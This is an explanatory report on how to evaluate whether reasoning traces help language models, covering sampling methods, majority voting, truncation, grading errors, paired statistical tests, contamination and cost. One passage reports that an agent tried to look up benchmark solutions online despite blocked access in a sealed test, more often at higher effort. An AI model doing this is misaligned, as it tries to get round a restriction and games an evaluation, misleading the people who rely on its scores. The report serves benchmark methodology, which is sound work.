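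### Open problems in mathematics

AI systems solved open problems in mathematics in 2026, including famous ones. No solutions existed for them to copy, so models can do more than repeat what they read in training. But these results don't rule out sharpening, because a base model can give a small probability to a proof that nobody has written. To test sharpening on these problems, researchers would have to let the base model behind such a system attempt them an enormous number of times and check every proof.

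The result would still depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a base model has a one-in-a-million chance of solving a problem, and training raises it to one in 100. With 1,024 attempts, the base model succeeds about 0.1% of the time and the trained model almost always, so training appears to have created an ability. With ten million attempts, both almost always succeed, and the same change looks like sharpening. Zhang and colleagues point out more generally that a limited number of samples cannot reveal every solution a model could write. Yue and colleagues concede that even generating tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution.

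A base model that would need a billion attempts to solve an open problem can't solve it in practice. Training that makes the number of attempts practical has added a useful ability, even if the base model already gave the solution some tiny probability. Experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, most of them on problems that people had already solved, provide little evidence of how often this happens in the largest systems.

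### Better answers without long traces

If a base model already contains good solutions, better sampling might find them without further training. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) tried this with power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power (4 in their case) and so favours responses that were already likely.

Lowering the temperature also favours likely text, but it does so one token at a time. Suppose a response can begin with A or B. A leads to one possible response, with a probability of 0.4, and B leads to three, each with a probability of 0.2. Squaring the probabilities of the first tokens gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so a low temperature favours B. Squaring the probabilities of whole responses gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so power sampling favours A. Power sampling can therefore avoid a likely first token that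 leads only to less likely responses.

No program can compute the probability of every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and keeps the old or the new version, with odds that depend on how probable each one is under the model. It repeats this ten times before adding the next block. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in per cent.

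| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

Power sampling from the base model came close to the trained model on mathematics and beat it on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. Its answers were about as long, at 679 tokens against the trained model's 671. They also stayed varied, and power sampling did better than the trained model whenever both were allowed more than one attempt per problem. Lowering the base model's temperature was enough to produce two thirds of the trained model's gain on MATH-500, so much of what training seemed to add was a less random choice of tokens.

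Power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as it kept. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well in 13 of 16 tests. The larger problem is that power sampling helps less on harder questions. When Zhang and colleagues tried the original method on Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning reached 84.4%. Their ordinary sampling already used a fairly low temperature of 0.6, which probably left less for power sampling to add. On AIME, power sampling gave no consistent gain. More of its responses ended without an answer (22.4%, up from 12.2%), so the limit of 8,192 tokens may have contributed.

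A model that has already learned to reason can also do well without its reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B a false trace that read "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then wrote a solution straight away. On two sets of formal proofs, it did as well as with real thinking at every number of attempts tested, using less than a third of the tokens. On mathematics and programming, it did worse with one attempt but caught up by the largest number tested, 16 or 64 depending on the benchmark.

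The most quoted result is from the AMC 2023 competition, where the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with thinking, both under a limit of about 700 tokens. Truncation again explains most of the gap, since few traces can finish in 700 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking was better for a single attempt, but skipping it was better for two or more. The answers without thinking still contained worked steps, so the experiment compares short working with long working. The model had also been trained on R1's traces, and it clearly beat the ordinary instruct model on AIME and programming in both modes. Much of the benefit of reasoning training therefore remained without the trace.

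Several short attempts can run in parallel, which makes them faster than one long trace. On proofs that a program could check, Ma and colleagues got better results from parallel attempts without thinking, with a seventh of the delay and as little as a quarter of the tokens. Such comparisons depend on giving both methods the same amount of computation.

### When wrong answers agree

Most questions have no program that can check the answer, so a user with several attempts usually takes a majority vote. Whether that works depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model is right in 3 of 8 attempts, the right answer wins the vote when the five wrong answers all differ, but loses when four of them agree.

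Althoubi measured this agreement with a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If a model gives n wrong answers, and n_a of them are the particular answer a, then

C = sum over a of n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

In the example, C is 0 when all five wrong answers differ and (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6 when four agree. The study collected 74,944 answers from eight models, half of them from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. The table shows those two models' results, with reasoning off first in each cell. The last two columns give the percentage of problems that the model got right in fewer than half of its attempts.

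| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Mostly wrong, 8B | Mostly wrong, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.30 / 0.49 | 11.4 / 3.4 | 11.8 / 3.0 |
| AIME | 0.14 / 0.26 | 0.10 / 0.19 | 79.8 / 17.0 | 78.7 / 13.9 |
| AMC | 0.22 / 0.25 | 0.16 / 0.59 | 30.5 / 6.0 | 31.4 / 4.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.61 / 0.74 | 47.0 / 33.9 | 38.8 / 27.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.59 / 0.77 | 21.4 / 15.0 | 18.6 / 11.4 |

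In all ten comparisons, a model's wrong answers to a problem matched each other more often when reasoning was on. This could be because reasoning leaves only the hardest problems unsolved, and these have tempting wrong answers. Althoubi checked this by using only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode, and wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems. Both modes use the same weights, so reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference; writing a reasoning trace also makes a model's mistakes more uniform.

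Althoubi's result seems to conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that longer thinking makes answers more varied. But Ghosal and colleagues forced models to keep thinking past the point where they would have stopped, whereas Althoubi compared ordinary thinking with none. A model's answers could become more uniform with ordinary thinking, then more varied again when it is forced to continue.

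More uniform mistakes should make voting less useful, and at first it seemed that they did. On MATH-500, going from one attempt to a vote among eight raised accuracy by 3.5 points for the four non-reasoning models (counting Qwen3 with reasoning off) and by only 1.1 points for the four reasoning models. But the reasoning models were already right about 95% of the time or more, so they had little left to gain. Althoubi corrected for this by dividing each gain by the available headroom:

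share of headroom gained = (accuracy with 8 − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1)

For Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, accuracy rose from 94.8% to 96.4%, or 31% of the 5.2 points available. With reasoning off, it rose from 84.4% to 89.4%, or 32% of the 15.6 points available. Across all eight models, the average share of available points gained was 25.0% for the reasoning models and 24.9% for the others, so the apparent penalty disappeared. On the other four benchmarks, the reasoning models gained a larger share, 16.3% compared with 9.1%.

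The penalty disappears because reasoning also reduces the share of problems that a model usually gets wrong, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Voting matters mainly on these problems, since on the rest the right answer wins anyway. Voting may still work less well on them for reasoning models. When at least one attempt was right, voting selected the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for non-reasoning models, but there were too few such problems to establish a difference.

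Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer itself was associated with correct answers when reasoning was off and with wrong answers when it was on. With reasoning on, the trace has usually determined the answer before the model writes it, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly the trace reached its conclusion.

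## What should an evaluation check before crediting or blaming reasoning?

Many reported gains and losses have explanations other than reasoning. An evaluator can rule out most of them with a few extra runs and careful counting. The checks that can invalidate a whole comparison come first, because testing whether a gap is statistically significant is pointless if the gap comes from unfinished answers.

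| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the comparison that fits the question | Blaming reasoning for other differences in training |
| 2. Confirm that the setting changes the reasoning | Comparing a condition with itself |
| 3. Count unfinished answers and rerun with more room | Mistaking a token limit for a lack of ability |
| 4. Check how the grading program finds the answer | Marking right answers wrong |
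| 5. Vary the answer format and sampling settings | Treating a quirk of one set-up as a general result |
| 6. Test several effort levels | Judging all reasoning by one setting |
| 7. Count right, wrong and declined answers separately | Missing a change in how often the model guesses |
| 8. Repeat the runs and use a paired test | Mistaking chance for an effect |
| 9. Look for memorised or leaked answers | Confusing recall or lookup with reasoning |
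| 10. Compare with majority voting at equal cost | Crediting reasoning with a gain that cheaper methods also give |

### The comparison and the switch

The right comparison depends on what the evaluation is for. Someone choosing between two products should compare those products, even if their training differs greatly, and someone deciding how much reasoning to pay for should compare one model at different effort levels. Showing that the reasoning trace itself helped or hurt requires comparing the same model with reasoning on and off.

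The evaluator then has to confirm that the switch for turning thinking on or off works. Althoubi says that Bahuguna's attempt failed because the provider ignored the instruction, but Bahuguna's own paper, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), reports that the provider does honour the control and that two ways of writing the instruction had the same effect. In a run with thinking off, none of the 1,253 responses contained reasoning tokens. Matching results from two versions of an instruction could mean that both worked or that both failed, and only a further run with thinking definitely on can show which.

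Leaving the thinking setting blank is also risky, because defaults differ between models. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) lists the documented defaults of several models as of July 2026. If a request did not mention thinking, Claude Opus 4.8 ran without it, Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted it to the question, and Claude Fable 5 always used it. An evaluator who left the setting blank for all three would compare a non-reasoning model with two reasoning ones.

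One test question isn't enough to verify whether thinking is on. When Moon sent Sonnet 5 a single easy question with the thinking setting left blank, the response contained no reasoning tokens. Thinking could have been off, or the model could have used no reasoning tokens on that question. On competition mathematics, the same blank setting produced reasoning tokens in 140 of 150 calls. A useful report therefore gives the share of responses with reasoning tokens in each mode, and the number of reasoning tokens in those responses.

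### Unfinished and misread answers

The next step is to count how many responses stopped at the token limit. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K at seven token limits. Accuracy was 0.1% at 8 tokens, 51.6% at 256, 92.0% at 512 and 93.2% at 1,024. Over the same range, the share of responses that hit the limit fell from 100% to 0.2%.

Verma recommends setting aside some questions and raising the token limit on them until hardly any responses reach it and accuracy levels off. These questions should be a random sample, because a benchmark's first few problems may need shorter responses than the rest. Bahuguna tried a limit of 6,144 tokens on the first eight problems of a science benchmark, and all 32 responses finished. In the main run, 29% of responses hit the limit, because the other problems needed responses about 1.7 times as long. Bahuguna did not score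 that run, because the result would have described only the responses short enough to fit. The model had thinking switched off, so unfinished responses are worth counting in both modes.

Even with the same limit, one mode may finish nearly all its answers and the other only half, so Bahuguna compares conditions only when they answer a similar share of the questions. If a higher limit costs too much, the evaluator can still report a range. Suppose thinking gets 70% of questions right and leaves 15% unfinished. With enough room to finish, its accuracy would be between 70% and 85%, so if the direct mode scores 75%, the evaluator can't tell which mode is better.

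Finished answers can still lose marks if the grading program misreads them. Verma scored one fixed set of Qwen3-8B's GSM8K responses with three programs. One took the last number in the text and gave 90.4%, and another looked for a number after a set marker and gave 87.9%. The third searched more loosely for typical phrases and equals signs and gave 54.6%. The 36-point spread came entirely from the grading.

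Misread answers matter more when one mode writes much more text, because a long trace contains many numbers that aren't the answer. Removing the trace before grading avoids part of the problem. The evaluator should also read some responses from both modes that the grading program marked wrong. If the program misread one in ten of those responses, a random sample of 50 would include at least one misread answer more than 99% of the time. On multiple-choice tests, listing the distinct answers the program found also helps. Althoubi's program found 20 different answers from one model on a four-option benchmark, until he excluded the responses it could not match to an option.

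### Formats, settings and effort levels

A deficit may exist only when questions come with answer options, as Gong and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B on a theory-of-mind test. The evaluator should therefore test questions both with and without options, or shuffle the options if a question doesn't make sense without them, which is an easy alternative. Althoubi cites an experiment in which shuffling lowered the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%, which suggests that many of the majorities depended on an option's position in the list rather than its content.

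Sampling settings and software can change a model's score as much as reasoning does. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three mathematics benchmarks. Changing only the temperature changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and higher temperatures gave the best results. Running the same test on different computers changed accuracy by up to 8 points. Switching between two evaluation programs usually changed scores by a point or two, but one model scored 22.2% on AIME 2024 with one program and 17.7% with the other.

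The reasoning and non-reasoning modes should run on the same hardware and software. Temperature is harder to decide because Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best settings for each model, but isolating the effect of the reasoning trace requires equal settings, which may put one mode at a disadvantage. The evaluator can run the comparison both ways. If the reasoning mode scores lower than the non-reasoning mode at temperature 0 but higher at its own recommended temperature, the temperature setting caused the deficit.

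Testing several effort levels shows whether a deficit comes from reasoning in general or only from too much of it. It also helps identify chance results. If effort made no difference, scores at four levels would fall with each increase in effort only 1 time in 24, so a steady decline is much stronger evidence than a low score at only one level.

More comparisons also produce more false positives. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Althoubi's 280 tests of confidence weighting would be expected to produce 14 such results by chance, but produced five. The standard protection is to name the main comparison before seeing any results and to apply a stricter threshold to the rest. It also helps to record predictions in advance, as Althoubi did with 16 numerical predictions. Five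 failed, and three of those failures led him to rewrite or withdraw a claim.

### Sorting the outcomes

In a single accuracy figure, a wrong answer, an "I don't know" and a crashed request all count the same. Moon sorts calls into five categories: right, wrong, no answer because of the token limit, no answer for another reason, and provider failure. For factual questions, an evaluator should add a category for declined answers, since reasoning can change how often a model guesses without changing its factual knowledge.

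The rules for sorting responses also need to be set in advance. In Moon's scheme, a valid final answer is scored as right or wrong even if the response then reached the limit. Calls without an answer still count towards the total number of attempts and the total cost. Dropping them would favour a mode that answers easy questions but reaches the limit on hard ones.

### Repeated runs

Because of random sampling, the same model can get different scores on the same test. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each of their nine models 20 times and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The variation was largest on small benchmarks such as AIME 2024, where each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten runs on a benchmark of this size.

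Even ten runs may not be enough to detect a small effect. The 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. The average of ten runs then has a standard error of 4.8/√10, or about 1.5 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 2.1 points. Chance alone will often produce differences of up to about 4.2 points, so a 3-point gap between two modes would not be clear evidence of a real difference.

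Running the same problems more times gives a more precise score on those problems, but it can't show whether the result would hold on others. Moon ran each of 30 problems five times in each condition. He used the bootstrap to calculate a confidence interval, rather than treating the 150 runs per condition as independent observations. A program draws 30 problems at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, keeps all the runs for each problem drawn, and calculates the difference between the conditions. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

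Moon's main experiment also found a cost difference between two conditions that should have been identical. It compared Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort with the same model when the request left out the effort setting, for which the documented default was high. Accuracy differed by 1.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +4.7, which is consistent with no difference. But the calls that asked for high effort cost about 15% more, and the interval for that difference excluded zero. Moon queued each high-effort call before its partner, so he could not rule out an effect of the order. An evaluator can run one condition twice in random order to learn how large a difference the set-up produces by itself.

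### Paired tests

Both modes should answer the same questions, so that the evaluator can compare them question by question. The exact sign test uses only the questions that one mode got right and the other got wrong, because the rest don't show which mode is better. If the modes are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got such a question right.

GPT-5.6-sol provides an example. When its effort rose from high to extra-high on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, Sun and colleagues found that it lost eight tasks and gained five. The question is how often 13 coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 5. There are 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sequences of tosses, and 2,380 of them have five heads or fewer. Counting equally uneven splits in the other direction doubles this number:

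p = 2 × 2,380 / 8,192 ≈ 0.58

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so the drop is indistinguishable from noise. With 13 changed tasks, the split would have to be at least 11 to 2 to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

The test could easily have missed a real loss from extra effort, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from about −11 to +5 percentage points. The result is clearer on GPQA-Diamond, where the imbalance was larger. At medium effort, Inkling solved 21 questions it had missed at low effort and missed five it had solved, a net gain of 16. The same test gives a p-value of about 0.002.

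The sign test can also compare results across models. All eight models that Sun and colleagues tested at their highest effort solved fewer SWE-Bench Pro tasks once the leaked solutions were gone, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008. This calculation assumes the eight results are independent, but three of the models come from the GPT-5.6 family and all eight attempted the same tasks, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

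### How many questions a 3-point difference needs

Score each question +1 for a gain, −1 for a loss and 0 for no change. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, δ. If a share d of the questions changes, the scores have a variance of d − δ². To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, which requires

n = 2.8² × (d − δ²) / δ²

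questions. The table gives the results for a 3-point difference, with δ = 0.03.

| Share of questions that change | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 430 |
| 10% | 860 |
| 15% | 1,300 |
| 20% | 1,730 |

In the Terminal-Bench example, about 15% of the tasks had different results in the two modes. At that rate, reliably detecting a 3-point difference would take roughly 1,300 tasks, 15 times as many as the benchmark has. If each mode answered different questions, with accuracy around 85%, each would need about 2,400 questions. Averaging several attempts at each question reduces the number of questions needed if much of the change between modes comes from random sampling.

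### Memorised and leaked answers

Models may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training. If so, they can recall answers without working them out, which inflates their scores in direct mode. Reasoning may then appear useless even if it would help on similar questions the models hadn't seen.

A correct answer to a hard problem after very little computation can be a sign that the model recalled the answer. In early tests, Moon found that Claude Sonnet 5 at low effort correctly answered two AIME 2025 problems with about 10 billed output tokens each, too few to include any hidden reasoning. On the AIME 2026 problems in the same positions, it used 755 and 1,627 tokens. A blind guess at an AIME answer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, so recall is the likely explanation for the 2025 answers. However, problems in the same position can differ in difficulty, and Moon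 does not treat the higher token use as proof that the 2026 set is uncontaminated.

A short response is evidence of memorization only if its answer is right. On one AIME 2026 problem, Sonnet 5 with the effort setting left out gave five wrong answers for $0.000648 each. At high effort, it gave some wrong answers at that price and one right answer for $0.39, about 600 times as much. The cheap answers were apparently guessed rather than memorized.

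A gain that disappears on newer questions is another warning sign. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested LIMR, a model trained by reinforcement learning from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. LIMR beat its base model on AIME 2024, 30.7% to 20.7%, but scored slightly lower on AIME 2025, 7.8% to 8.7%. Hochlehnert and colleagues found similar drops in other models trained this way and attributed them to overfitting. Overfitting can happen even if no test question appears in the training data, for example when developers keep adjusting a method until it does well on a familiar benchmark.

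Agents can also look up answers during the test, which usually inflates the benefit of high effort. Even when online access was blocked in the sealed version of SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6-sol tried to find solutions online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at extra-high effort. These attempts failed, but they used up steps and money. Evaluators therefore need to read the agent's commands as well as its final score.

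### Cost and the voting baseline

A fair cost comparison uses the actual bill, because the listed price per token is a poor guide to it. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of eight reasoning models on each of nine benchmarks. In 55 of the 252 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 78% below GPT-5.2's, but its total bill was 22% higher. On one AIME problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 thinking tokens and Gemini used more than 11,000. According to Moon, a later version of the study found reversals in about a third of 336 comparisons.

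The cost of answering a single question is also unpredictable. When Chen and colleagues sent a model the same question repeatedly, the number of thinking tokens varied by up to 9.7 times between runs. A cost estimate from one run of a few questions may therefore be badly wrong, and it needs a confidence interval just as an accuracy estimate does.

Dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of right answers combines cost and accuracy. In Moon's AIME 2026 test, Claude Sonnet 5, set to high effort, cost 8.7 cents per right answer, while GPT-5.6 Terra, at its default effort, cost 2.5 cents. Claude Fable 5 cost 21.6 cents but got all 30 problems right. Cost per right answer doesn't show whether those extra right answers are worth the price, so an evaluation should also report accuracy.

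Waiting time can matter more than the bill. Sun and colleagues valued a user's time at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour. At that rate, waiting made up more than 80% of the total cost for GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench at every setting they compared. Compared with always using extra-high effort, starting at low effort and switching to extra-high only after a failure cut the bill by 4.8% but the total cost by 19.5%.

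If thinking scores higher, the last step is to give the direct mode the same compute budget. When thinking uses five times as much compute per question, the fair comparison is a majority vote among five direct answers. In earlier experiments with small student models, a larger instruct model was also a strong baseline at equal compute. This baseline also works for tasks such as essays, where a majority vote is impossible because no two answers match.

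The evaluator has to run the majority vote, because voting doesn't always improve accuracy. On a question with two possible answers, a vote among five attempts raises a 60% chance of being right to 68%, but lowers a 40% chance to 32%. Bahuguna found both effects on GPQA-Diamond. A vote among 64 attempts made Qwen2.5-7B less likely to be right on 56.6% of the questions. Its average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because the gains on some others were larger.

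### An invented result: "thinking mode scores 4 points lower"

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 500 science questions, once with thinking off and once with it on, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The model gets 400 right with thinking off (80%) and 380 with it on (76%). With thinking on, it misses 40 questions it had answered correctly with thinking off, and correctly answers 20 it had missed. A sign test gives a p-value of about 0.01, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The evaluator plans to report that reasoning harms scientific knowledge.

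The token counts confirm that the switch worked, but 30 of the thinking responses stopped at the limit without an answer. The evaluator reruns those questions in both modes with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The direct results stay the same, and thinking gets 24 of the 30 right. Direct mode had got 18 of those 24 right and six wrong, so thinking's losses fall from 40 to 22 and its gains rise from 20 to 26. Its score becomes 404 out of 500, which removes the deficit, and the p-value is now about 0.67.

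If every response had finished, other findings could still have changed the verdict.

| Finding | Verdict on the 4-point deficit |
|---|---|
| The two "modes" are separately trained siblings | It describes two products and says little about reasoning |
| Neither mode produced reasoning tokens | The evaluator compared one condition with itself |
| The program misread 20 right answers in the thinking mode | Grading caused the deficit |
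| The deficit disappears without answer options | It applies only to multiple choice |
| Thinking loses at high effort but not at low or medium | Too much reasoning hurts, but some does not |
| Thinking gave 30 wrong answers and declined 90 questions; the direct mode gave 100 wrong answers | Thinking is better wherever a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains |
| Ten more runs on the same questions show no difference | The first result was probably chance |
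| Thinking leads by 6 points on questions written after the model's training | Memorised answers probably raised the direct score |

The comparison with voting would matter only if thinking beat a single direct answer. Suppose that, given more tokens, thinking scored 3 points higher than a single direct answer at five times the cost, while a vote among five direct answers scored 4 points higher. Thinking would then improve accuracy, but voting would improve it more for about the same cost.

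If the 4-point deficit remained after every check, the evaluator could report that turning thinking on lowers this model's accuracy on questions of this kind. To test whether the content of the trace is responsible, the evaluator could replace it with filler of the same length, as Gekhman and colleagues did for factual recall. The content would be the likely cause if accuracy recovered, but if accuracy stayed low, the extra text between the question and the answer might be enough to cause the deficit.
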